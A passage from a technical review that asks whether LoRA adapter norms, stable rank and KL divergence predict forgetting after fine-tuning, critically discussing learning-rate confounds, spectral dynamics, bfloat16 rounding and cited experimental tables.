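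Here W has m rows and n columns, σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the starting entries of A and B, and σ_G is the standard deviation of the gradient's entries. Full fine-tuning has the same formula without the factor r(nσ_A⁴ + mσ_B⁴). If B starts at zero and σ_A² is 1/n, that factor equals r/n. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-wide matrix, r/n is 1/256, so the squared norm grows 256 times more slowly than in full fine-tuning and the norm is 16 times smaller.

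Under this law, doubling the learning rate doubles the norm, and so does quadrupling the number of steps or the rank. Two adapters trained on the same examples could therefore have very different norms.

The law rests on strong assumptions, though. Its derivation treats the gradient at each step as random noise, independent of earlier steps and of the current A and B, so the norm of the update grows with the square root of time. When a model is learning, its gradients partly align across steps, and a steady gradient would make the norm grow in proportion to time. The law also describes plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use Adam. It is more reliable for identifying which settings matter than for calculating a norm.

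In the small network, the norms of A and B hardly changed during training, even though the loss fell significantly. These norms are therefore poor measures of training even when nobody has rescaled the factors.

### PiSSA and the size of the start

PiSSA initialises A and B from the strongest pieces of W because these supposedly carry the most important features. Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that these pieces are large, so A and B start large and, by the growth law, the update grows faster.

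One experiment kept the size of PiSSA's starting product but replaced its directions with sine waves unrelated to W. On LLaMA-2-7B, PiSSA's average score across four mathematics and coding tests and two ranks fell only from 25.0 to 24.3. The same replacement changed MiLoRA's average from 21.1 to 21.2. Most of PiSSA's advantage over MiLoRA therefore survived without any information from the singular vectors.

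LoRA-GA, which takes its starting directions from the gradient on the new task, was an exception. Its average fell from 27.4 to 23.6, and its rank-16 score on GSM8K fell from 45.7% to 30.9%. Zhang and colleagues count this in favour of their theory, because they prove that LoRA-GA's directions maximise the size of the first gradients. But the starting sizes were the same in both versions, so the directions mattered. Starting size explains much of these methods' performance, though they describe magnitude's role as primary but not universal.

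Their own method, LoRAM, combines the sine-wave directions with a starting size from a simple formula. These are the GSM8K scores for LLaMA-2-7B after one pass through 100,000 mathematics examples, all at a learning rate of 0.00002:

| Method | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| MiLoRA | 29.7 | 39.8 |
| LoRA | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| LoRA+ | 31.7 | 40.4 |
| PiSSA | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| rsLoRA | 39.0 | 50.4 |
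| LoRAM | 40.3 | 51.1 |

Full fine-tuning scored 60.3, higher than any of the adapters, and adapters with larger initialisations or scaling factors mostly came closer to that score. This is good evidence that too small an update can hold back learning. The scores measure only the skill being trained, so they are not evidence about forgetting or safety. If larger updates also cause more forgetting, the settings that improve the trained skill would also make forgetting worse.

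A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the learning rate was too low. With a tenfold higher rate, the rank-16 GSM8K scores rose to 46.6 for MiLoRA, 52.5 for PiSSA and 53.3 for LoRAM. MiLoRA, the weakest method in the table, gained 16.9 points, nearly twice the 8.8-point gap between LoRA and LoRAM. But at rank 128, the higher rate lowered PiSSA's score on commonsense questions from 77.3 to 67.1, while raising MiLoRA's from 74.3 to 79.0.

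### Results after tuning the learning rate

Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 papers that proposed improvements to LoRA and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one of the 64 tuned the learning rate and batch size and also compared several ranks.

They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The tasks were mathematics, coding, commonsense reasoning and instruction following, though they did not use every model for every task. They kept the scaling factor at 1 and tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over ranges wide enough to include each method's best. They trained every configuration three times, except with the Llama models.

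The differences between methods nearly vanished. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods lay within 0.84 percentage points, and on commonsense reasoning with Gemma-3-1B all ten peaked at about 37%. The main mathematics and coding tests on the larger models compared only LoRA and four variants, with gaps of 0.43 to 1.81 points. When Lee and colleagues also varied the rank with Gemma-3-1B, the largest gap was 2.15 points. The best learning rates differed far more than the best scores, as these mathematics scores for Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 and batch size 64 show:

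| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.000063 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

At a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA would have looked far better than LoRA, while at 0.00063 LoRA would have looked slightly better. Their best scores, 20.5 and 20.7, differ by no more than the variation between runs. A comparison of forgetting would depend just as much on the learning rate. At 0.00002, the PiSSA adapter would have learned much more than the LoRA adapter, so any extra forgetting under PiSSA might come from the extra learning.

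Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss. For a loss of ½λθ², where θ is a single weight and λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. This moves θ towards zero only if η is below 2/λ. With many weights, the largest curvature sets the limit, which makes the relevant λ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, this eigenvalue was typically about ten times as large for PiSSA as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's.

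Curvature and learning rate matched less closely for other methods. LoRA-GA and a variant called OLoRA had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but needed a learning rate only 18 times lower. On Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 0.0011, PiSSA still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on coding, while every other method had fallen to near zero on at least one of them. This also fits the theory badly, because PiSSA should have failed first if initial curvature alone determined the outcome.

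The curvature explanation is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account. The loss depends on B through the product BA, so the same step in B changes the weights more when A is larger, and the curvature along B grows with the square of A's size. Starting with larger factors therefore speeds up the update and lowers the highest safe learning rate.

He and colleagues found the same pattern with more methods, testing 20 variants on Llama-3.1-8B at eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and LoRA 52.82%. At 0.0001, the best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one question out of 1,319. They attribute the gap at the lowest rate to LoRA's small gradients, since LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times larger. They trained each configuration with only one random seed, so their rankings of close methods mean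 little, but an 11-point gap that disappears at a higher rate is hard to explain by chance.

Neither study proves that all variants are equivalent. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, another method that starts from the gradient, which reportedly kept an advantage of about two points after thorough tuning. They also say that accuracy on the new task isn't the only criterion, and that some variants may forget less. The MiLoRA paper reported less forgetting, but MiLoRA also starts with much smaller factors than PiSSA. Showing that its directions protect old abilities would require comparing it with other methods that have learned the new task equally well.

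The best learning rate may also change with the adapter's rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) presents a theory of how the learning rate should scale with the model's width and the adapter's rank. An experiment that varies rank at a single learning rate may partly be comparing a well-tuned adapter with a badly tuned one.

### The spectrum changes during training

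Measures of spread don't depend on the overall size of ΔW, so they might seem safe from these problems. But strong and weak directions can grow at different speeds, which changes the shape of the spectrum during training. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Batra, in *Spectral Dynamics of Low-Rank Adaptation*, a 2026 workshop paper, give an approximate formula for this:

σᵢ(t) ≈ λᵢ tanh²(λᵢt/√2)

Here λᵢ is the i-th singular value of the ideal update that training is approaching, and σᵢ(t) is the corresponding singular value at time t. If the ideal update has singular values 2 and 1, the formula gives:

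| Time t | σ₁ | σ₂ | Frobenius norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.37 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.79 | 2.12 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 2.21 | 1.22 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.25 |

Early in training, each singular value is roughly proportional to λᵢ³, so the first is about eight times the second. The ratio falls to two only at the end of training. Between t = 2 and t = 3, the norm rises by 4%, while the second singular value rises by 20%.

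Time in this formula is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so two adapters trained on the same data for the same number of steps can have different stable ranks just because their learning rates differ. Norm and stable rank also rise together in the example. If forgetting grows during training as well, stable rank will correlate with forgetting across checkpoints, even though it can't measure the size of an update.

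The formula describes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no Adam. It also treats the singular values as if they evolved separately. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) and *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) both study simple matrix problems where the singular values do evolve separately, but only because the starting values are specially chosen. The first lines up the starting factors with the singular vectors of the target, and the second uses a similar spectral start. Starting A at random gives no such alignment. The formula also leaves out the size of the starting values, which is central to Zhang and colleagues' growth law. Karuturi and colleagues report that their predictions held on BERT-base, Llama-3-8B and an image model, but the formula is best treated as an illustration.

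A different optimiser can reverse the trend. Muon makes all the directions in a step about equally strong. *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* (2026) shows that, in an idealised version of Muon, all active singular values grow at the same rate until the smallest reaches its target. With targets of 2 and 1, the stable rank would stay at 2 until both singular values reached 1, then fall to 1.25. The final update is the same as before, but an early checkpoint has a stable rank of 2 under Muon and close to 1 under gradient flow.

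A higher LoRA rank r doesn't guarantee a flatter spectrum. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) proves that, early in training with small gradient descent steps, the stable rank of each update is at most a constant multiple of the gradient's stable rank. If the gradient has only a few strong directions, so does the update, even when r is large.

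Real adapters don't all follow the pattern in the table. *LoRA-Lens* tracked the fraction of each adapter's rank that carries meaningful energy, in five models from three families. During training this fraction fell from 1.0 to between 0.43 and 0.83, so the spectra became more concentrated. This fraction can move in the opposite direction to stable rank, but the result is still a reason not to assume that spread increases with training.

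The same work shows why concentration is hard to interpret. The updates to the value matrices became two to three times as compressed as those to the query matrices, yet in three of the models the B factors for the value matrices were about 30 to 350 times more sensitive to small changes, as measured by Fisher information.

*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* looked at the stable rank of the whole matrix, W + ΔW. Accuracy was high while the stable rank stayed close to its pretrained value, and declined once the stable rank passed some threshold. The stable rank drifted further from its pretrained value as training continued, so the length of training could explain both the drift and the decline in accuracy. The threshold also depended on the task and the model, so a threshold from one model wouldn't transfer to another.

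### Controls for a fair test

Norm can correlate with forgetting even if it has no effect of its own. Suppose two training runs both show forgetting of 1, 2 and 3 points at three checkpoints. The norms at those checkpoints are 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 2, 4 and 6 in the other. At every checkpoint, doubling the norm makes no difference to forgetting. Yet the Spearman correlation across all six checkpoints is 0.79, because norm and forgetting both grow with the number of steps.

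A fair test needs adapters whose norms differ after the same number of steps. Developers can vary the norm by changing the starting values or the scaling factor, or by penalising the norm during training. They also need to account for batch size, because one pass through 100,000 examples takes about 1,560 steps at a batch size of 64 and about 390 at 256. He and colleagues found that LoRA's GSM8K score fell from 72.7 to 65.3 when the batch size rose to 256. Kazakov and Javat found that raising the batch size from 64 to 256 also lowered the effective rank of LoRA updates, at ranks 8, 64 and 256.

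The adapters should also have learned the new task equally well. The simplest way to ensure this is to stop each run when its loss on unseen examples of that task reaches a chosen value, and then compare norm with forgetting, KL or safety. Runs with a higher learning rate usually reach that loss in fewer steps, so a careful study would report one comparison matched on loss and another matched on steps. If norm predicts forgetting only when neither loss nor steps are matched, it may just reflect the amount of training.

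Each method and rank needs its own sweep of learning rates, wide enough for the best rate to lie inside the range. The sweep also shows whether the relation between norm and behaviour is the same at low and high rates. Learning rate also affects intruder dimensions and the misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause, so results from a single rate could mislead there too.

Several random seeds are essential, especially at high learning rates. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary LoRA at a batch size of 16, three runs at a learning rate of 0.0002 averaged 48.9% with a standard deviation of 0.4. At 0.0036, the average was 26.6% and the standard deviation 21.8, so some runs had collapsed and others had not. A few collapsed models with large norms could produce a strong correlation by themselves, but a developer could learn nothing from it about adapters that work.

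Rescaling a finished adapter avoids most of these problems, but it can't show whether norm correctly ranks adapters from different training runs. Testing that requires training many adapters under varied settings.

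## Weight change and KL divergence as predictors of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared several weight measures with KL divergence as predictors of forgetting in about 2,500 fine-tuned models. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even when both reach the same performance on the new task. To explain the difference, a measure would have to predict forgetting equally well for both methods. Training thousands of language models would have taken too much compute, so most of the comparison used a small image classifier, trained without adapters.

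### A task with many right answers

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. In ParityMNIST, a version made by Shenfeld and colleagues, the network names one of ten digits, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Language tasks often have many correct answers too.

The network had two hidden layers and about 536,000 weights. The experimenters first trained it jointly on 500 images each from ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They labelled each digit picture with a random digit of the right parity, so the labels did not favour one correct answer over another. They then fine-tuned the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured forgetting on FashionMNIST.

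They fine-tuned the model in five ways. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Two RL versions, one with a KL penalty and one without, rewarded any answer of the right parity. The fifth method, "oracle" SFT, drew its labels from whichever always-correct distribution was closest to the base model in KL. For example, if the base model gives even digits a total probability of 80% on a picture of a 4, this distribution drops the odd digits and multiplies each even digit's probability by 1.25.

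Models with the same accuracy on this task can have very different KLs, so the design separates the size of the change in a model's predictions from how well it has learned the task. Suppose the base model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. A fine-tuned model that keeps these probabilities is always right and has a forward KL of zero. Another that gives 96% to 0 and 1% to each of the other four is also always right, but its forward KL is 2.08.

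For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues used 15 learning rates between 0.000003 and 0.001, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data. They also kept checkpoints from the middle of training, for a total of about 500 models per method.

### The comparison of predictors

They then fitted a quadratic curve from each measure to forgetting, pooling all the methods. These are the R-squared values, with uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.02:

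| Measure | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

L1 measures add up absolute changes, and L2 measures take the square root of the sum of squared changes. Total variation is half the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities. Forward KL predicted the damage to clothing recognition even though it, like the other measures of output change, was computed only on pictures of digits.

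The spectral norm is a weak predictor of forgetting, with an R-squared of 0.58. Its typical prediction error is about 65% of the standard deviation of forgetting, compared with 20% for forward KL and 81% for the L1 weight change. It could still help to sort models roughly, but it would often put two similar ones in the wrong order. Shenfeld and colleagues found models that had not forgotten despite large weight changes, and others that had forgotten a good deal after small ones.

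The L2 distance between output distributions predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm did, so measuring the output doesn't guarantee a good prediction. One possible reason is that L2 distance levels off as a probability approaches zero, while forward KL keeps rising. If a correct digit's probability falls from 20% to 0.01% instead of to 1%, the absolute change in probability is 0.20 instead of 0.19, but the digit's contribution to forward KL is 1.52 instead of 0.60.

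Pooling the methods may make the weight measures look worse than they would within a single method. Suppose models with norms of 1, 2 and 3 forget 1, 2 and 3 points under one method and 3, 6 and 9 points under another. Norm predicts forgetting perfectly within each method, but the pooled R-squared is only 0.36. Shenfeld and colleagues found separate curves for different training objectives when they plotted activation change. They don't report R-squared separately for each method, so the table can't show how well the spectral norm would rank models all trained by SFT.

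The wide range of learning rates, however, makes forgetting easier to predict. The highest was over 300 times the lowest, so the models ranged from barely changed to heavily changed. Adapters trained with ordinary settings would probably differ less, and the same prediction errors would then give a lower R-squared. The table also omits the Frobenius norm, stable rank and effective rank, so it provides no direct test of three of the most common summaries of an adapter.

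Two further experiments suggest that KL is more than a by-product of the training method. Oracle SFT caused less forgetting than RL, even though SFT with arbitrary labels caused more. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. In both cases, the choice between SFT and RL affected forgetting only through the distribution the network learned. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that training steps with a larger KL change tended to point more directly towards higher FashionMNIST loss. They have no explanation for why a shift in predictions about digits should damage predictions about clothing.

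### Rank and sparsity

The table has no R-squared for rank because every method produced full-rank updates, so rank couldn't explain differences in forgetting. Stable rank or effective rank would have varied. Ordinary rank has the same problem among LoRA adapters, which usually reach the maximum rank their settings allow.

*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports almost the same forgetting at every LoRA rank from 1 to 32 when the tasks used nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The gradients had an effective rank close to 1 whatever the LoRA rank was, so the extra capacity made little difference. Forgetting varied more on real benchmarks, by 10% to 19% across ranks.

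Sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, seemed a more promising predictor of forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues had argued in 2025 that RL changes only a small part of a model while SFT changes nearly all of it, which might have explained why RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

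A bfloat16 number has only seven bits for its fractional part, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wide. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, and rounding discards any change smaller than half of that. If each training step moves such a weight by 0.000001, it takes about 61 steps in the same direction before the stored value changes. In general, the smallest change that alters the stored value is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight.

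Several groups have since measured the effect in language models. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that each RL step changed only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights of Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the 32-bit and 16-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter model in five RL settings and found that the sparsity arose in the conversion to 16 bits in all five.

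Rounding also explains why the effect is stronger in RL. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that RL usually needs lower learning rates than SFT, and reports that rates above about 0.000005 made its runs unstable. At such low rates, most single steps are too small to change a weight after rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a count that allows for the precision of bfloat16, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, against typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The count is therefore a crude measure of how many weights moved by more than a fraction of a percent, and it depends strongly on the learning rate.

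Rounding can also affect adapters when a developer merges one into bfloat16 weights. For example, adding 0.00005 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. The difference between the merged and original weights therefore has a different norm from the scaled product BA, and often a much higher rank, because rounding errors aren't confined to the adapter's few directions. Users of the merged model get this rounded change rather than the one that training produced, which is stored in the adapter file.

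### Why Fisher weighting did no better

Under the local theory, Fisher weighting should help because it accounts for how sensitive the output is to each direction of weight change. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so the weighted measure included information that forward KL on the new task lacked. Yet it predicted forgetting only as well as the spectral norm did. They don't explain why, but several limits of the theory could be responsible.

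First, the quadratic formula describes small steps around the base model, and many of these runs went much further. The formula can greatly underestimate the KL when the base model is confident. Suppose the base model assigns 99% probability to the correct one of two answers, and fine-tuning lowers that answer's logit by 5 and raises the other's by 5. The exact forward KL is 5.30, but the quadratic formula gives 0.50. A network that has learned FashionMNIST from 500 images may well be this confident about many of them, and changing the weights behind those predictions would then look fairly harmless under the Fisher matrix.

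A weighted L2 distance also normally uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it misses how changes to different weights can cancel. Finally, the formula estimates a change in probabilities, which can be large when a network becomes more confident in its correct answers, even though its accuracy doesn't fall.

Curvature can still be useful during training. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a curvature-based penalty to LoRA and reports a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, including on Llama-3.1-8B. The two results are compatible because the penalty discourages large weight changes in sensitive directions, which tends to keep the weights where the quadratic formula is more accurate, whereas a predictor has to work on finished models however far their weights have moved.

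### Results on larger models

Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks of other abilities. Forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R-squared of 0.71, so the typical error was 54% of the standard deviation of forgetting. They attribute the drop from 0.96 in the small network to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They did not publish the same table of weight measures for these models, so the gap in predictive power between KL and the spectral norm is unknown for language models and could be much narrower than in the small network.

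Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026), in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, fine-tuned a video search model, mostly with LoRA, to distinguish actions from their reversals, such as pushing a cup and pulling it. The model turns each clip and each query into a vector, or embedding, and returns the clips whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Across 82 fine-tuned models, general search performance had a correlation of 0.92 with how close the clip embeddings stayed to the base model's, and a weaker correlation with the Frobenius norm of the weight change.

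In some of their variants, a smaller norm did not mean less forgetting. Ordinary LoRA training gave an update with a norm of 2.14 and lowered general search accuracy from 58.4% to 54.7%. A penalty on changes in the embeddings gave a similar norm, 2.02, but kept accuracy within half a point of the base model's. Penalising the weight change itself made the norm at least three times smaller, yet accuracy fell to 56.6%, a larger drop than with the embedding penalty.

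The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because many of the 82 models were trained to keep their embeddings close to the original, and Oyama and colleagues measured closeness on the same general-search benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. However, the relation also held for models they made by averaging fine-tuned and original weights, without any penalty for moving the embeddings. Closeness of embeddings is also a different measure from KL. The result still supports the broader finding that forgetting depends on much more than the size of an update, and most of its evidence comes from adapters.

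### Where KL predicts badly

Forward KL has predicted forgetting less well in other groups' experiments. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then measured the average drop on other tasks, including safety tests. They compared SFT on a larger model's answers, "Self-SFT" on the base model's own correct answers, and GRPO. For two small models, they estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, or an R-squared of 0.27 for a linear fit.

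These are the results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with forgetting in percentage points:

| New task | Training | Forward KL | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| IFEval | GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU | SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | Self-SFT | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | SFT | 846.6 | 29.5 |
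| Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Much of the weakness comes from comparing different tasks. GRPO on Countdown had nearly 12 times the KL of Self-SFT on MMLU but caused about a fifteenth of the forgetting. (If these KLs are summed over whole answers, longer answers would raise them, which may partly explain Countdown's very large values.) Within a single task, across both models, the correlations are much higher, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the other tasks.

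Even those figures mostly reflect the contrast between GRPO, which had low KL and little forgetting, and the two kinds of SFT. When Chen and colleagues compared Self-SFT with SFT, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six cases. KL therefore separated GRPO from SFT well but predicted poorly which kind of SFT would cause more forgetting.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked the same relation in models that had learned facts from documents. One set, KUP, contains synthetic news that contradicts what the models already know, and the other, BioASQ, is biomedical. They measured the average KL per token on the training documents and compared it with forgetting on IFEval and on MATH, a test of hard mathematics problems:

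| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting on IFEval | Correlation with forgetting on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four BioASQ correlations are negative, so models with a higher KL tended to forget less. But each correlation is calculated from only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the four is close to that. The table is weak evidence against KL as a predictor of forgetting, though a relationship as strong as the one in the small network would probably have shown up even with six models.

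In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of the Qwen model on KUP lowered its MATH score by 25.4 points but its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by less than 2. The fine-tuned model has only one KL on the training documents and one weight norm, so neither number alone can explain the difference between the two tests. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the abilities that the model's earlier post-training had improved most, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Predicting the loss of a particular ability may therefore require knowing how the base model acquired it.

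*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports another counterexample, using the same language model as Shenfeld and colleagues, also trained on science questions. KL from the base model was larger for the RL model than for the SFT model, yet the RL model retained more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the base model relied on for the task, against 52% for the SFT model. However, RL started from the SFT model, not the base model, and KL was measured on tests of the old abilities. The result casts doubt on KL as a general measure of damage, but it doesn't directly test the claim about KL on the new task.

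### The cost of measuring KL

Unlike a weight measure, KL divergence requires running both the base model and the fine-tuned one, which makes it closer to the behavioural checks that weight measures are supposed to avoid. The version that worked best for Shenfeld and colleagues also needs inputs from the new task. The developer who trained an adapter has these inputs, but someone who downloads it may not know what it was trained on.

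Unlike testing old abilities directly, measuring KL doesn't require a benchmark for each ability that might have suffered. Developers can also track KL during training. Measuring it for a single adapter takes little compute if 100 examples are enough. But a company hosting 10,000 adapters would have to process a million examples and find suitable prompts for each adapter's task, whereas it could calculate all the norms from the adapter files alone.

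## Norm, rank and divergence under reinforcement learning and distillation

Three studies from 2026 used language models with LoRA adapters, unlike Shenfeld and colleagues' main comparison. They recorded the adapters' norm or rank and measured how the models' outputs changed. Two used GRPO, which reinforces sampled answers that score above their group's average, and the third used distillation.

### A bound on KL that rises with rank

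Developers who train with GRPO often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and calculating the penalty requires running the starting model too. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a low-rank adapter limits the drift enough without the penalty. They derived an upper bound on KL that rises with the adapter's rank, then measured KL at six ranks.

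The bound is for a single layer with k inputs and d outputs, in which a sigmoid function turns each output into a separate yes-or-no probability. Plain SGD trains the layer for t steps at learning rate η, and the gradient's size never exceeds G. The proof has four steps:

1. To first order, training changes the logits for an input x by (B₀ΔA + ΔBA₀)x, where A₀ and B₀ are the starting factors and ΔA and ΔB are their changes.
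2. If no log-probability changes by more than μ, then KL is at most μ exp(μ).
3. The change μ is at most √(rk) (‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖), where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm and √k is the typical length of x.
4. Each SGD step changes A in proportion to B, and B in proportion to A, so ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ grows by a factor of at most 1 + η√k G per step. If the starting entries are random with variance 1, ‖A₀‖ is about √r + √k and ‖B₀‖ is about √d + √r.

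Together these give

KL ≲ M exp(M), where M = C(2√r + √d + √k)²

and C depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, G and k, but not on r.

The √r in step 3, to which Rottman and colleagues attribute the effect of rank, is unnecessary. They bound the length of a product such as ΔBA₀x with a Frobenius norm, then replace that with √r times the spectral norm. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch an input, so the inequality holds without the √r. The final formula omits all of √(rk), but it should have kept the √k. With k = 2,048, this makes M about 45 times too small at any rank. Step 2 also treats the sigmoid outputs as a single probability distribution, though they needn't add up to 1.

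The remaining dependence on rank is weak. If d and k are both 2,048, √d + √k is about 90.5, while 2√r is 5.7 at rank 8 and 16 at rank 64, so raising the rank eightfold raises M by only 23%. If B starts at zero, as it normally does in LoRA, only √r + √k remains in the formula, and the increase is again 23%. The exponential can magnify this, but M exp(M) rises tenfold only if M is already about 9.3 at rank 8, where the bound on KL is about 97,000, too high to rule out anything of interest. Rottman and colleagues present the theorem as a heuristic, not a quantitative prediction, so the case for an effect of rank rests on their experiments.

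### Measured KL at ranks from 4 to 128

The study trained Gemma-3-1B-it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 300 steps at a batch size of 32, using ranks 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. In all three models, KL divergence from the starting model rose with rank and was about ten times as high at ranks 64 and 128 as at ranks 4 to 16. The study reports KL only as curves on a logarithmic scale and used one random seed per configuration, so neighbouring ranks can't be compared closely.

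The learning rate was 0.000005 at every rank, but Rottman and colleagues don't report α, so the scaling factor may or may not have varied with rank. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The first step of their optimizer, AdamW, moves every entry of B by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. On the input that produced the gradient, the adapter's r directions then all push each output the same way, so the output changes in proportion to r times the scaling factor. If α is fixed, the scaling factor is α/r and the rank cancels out. If the scaling factor itself is fixed, going from rank 8 to rank 64 makes the change in output eight times as large and the KL about 64 times as large, so the scaling convention alone could produce a tenfold rise.

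The higher-rank adapters may also have learned more. Without a KL penalty, Gemma's GSM8K score rose at every step in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. The other two models' scores didn't rise steadily with rank, so extra learning can't explain the whole pattern.

Rottman and colleagues also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma. The adapter's KL was about a tenth as high throughout training, and the KL penalty had only a modest effect on either method. Without the penalty, the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero, while the adapter's stayed just below 4. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes drop the penalty when they use LoRA, but weaker evidence that low rank itself keeps the KL low. At equal learning rates, a LoRA update grows much more slowly than a full one, and a smaller update would also lower the KL.

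### Similar norms, different changes in output

A cleaner test would hold the norm roughly constant and vary where the change falls. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, came close by freezing A and training only a small subset of the entries in B. They chose the subset either at random or by one of two gradient scores, computed on 50 examples before training. One score is the size of an entry's average gradient, which is high when the gradient keeps the same sign across examples. The other is the average squared gradient. They compared these subsets with full LoRA, which trains all of A and B.

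One experiment measured the change in output and the norm of B times the scaling factor at successive checkpoints during GRPO training on MATH. Both start at zero in every run. With full LoRA and with selected entries, the change in output grows with the norm, but selected entries produce more change for a given norm. Random subsets reach similar norms with almost no change in output, so a growing norm doesn't guarantee a growing shift in behaviour, even within a single run.

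The plots use the norm of B instead of the norm of the product BA. This is normally a mistake, but it should matter little here because the rows of A start out nearly perpendicular, each with a length of about √2. While A is frozen, the norm of BA is therefore about 1.4 times the norm of B for any subset. Full LoRA also trains A, but 2,000 steps at the Qwen models' learning rate of 0.000001 move an entry of A by at most about 0.002, and entries typically start at a size of 0.01 to 0.04.

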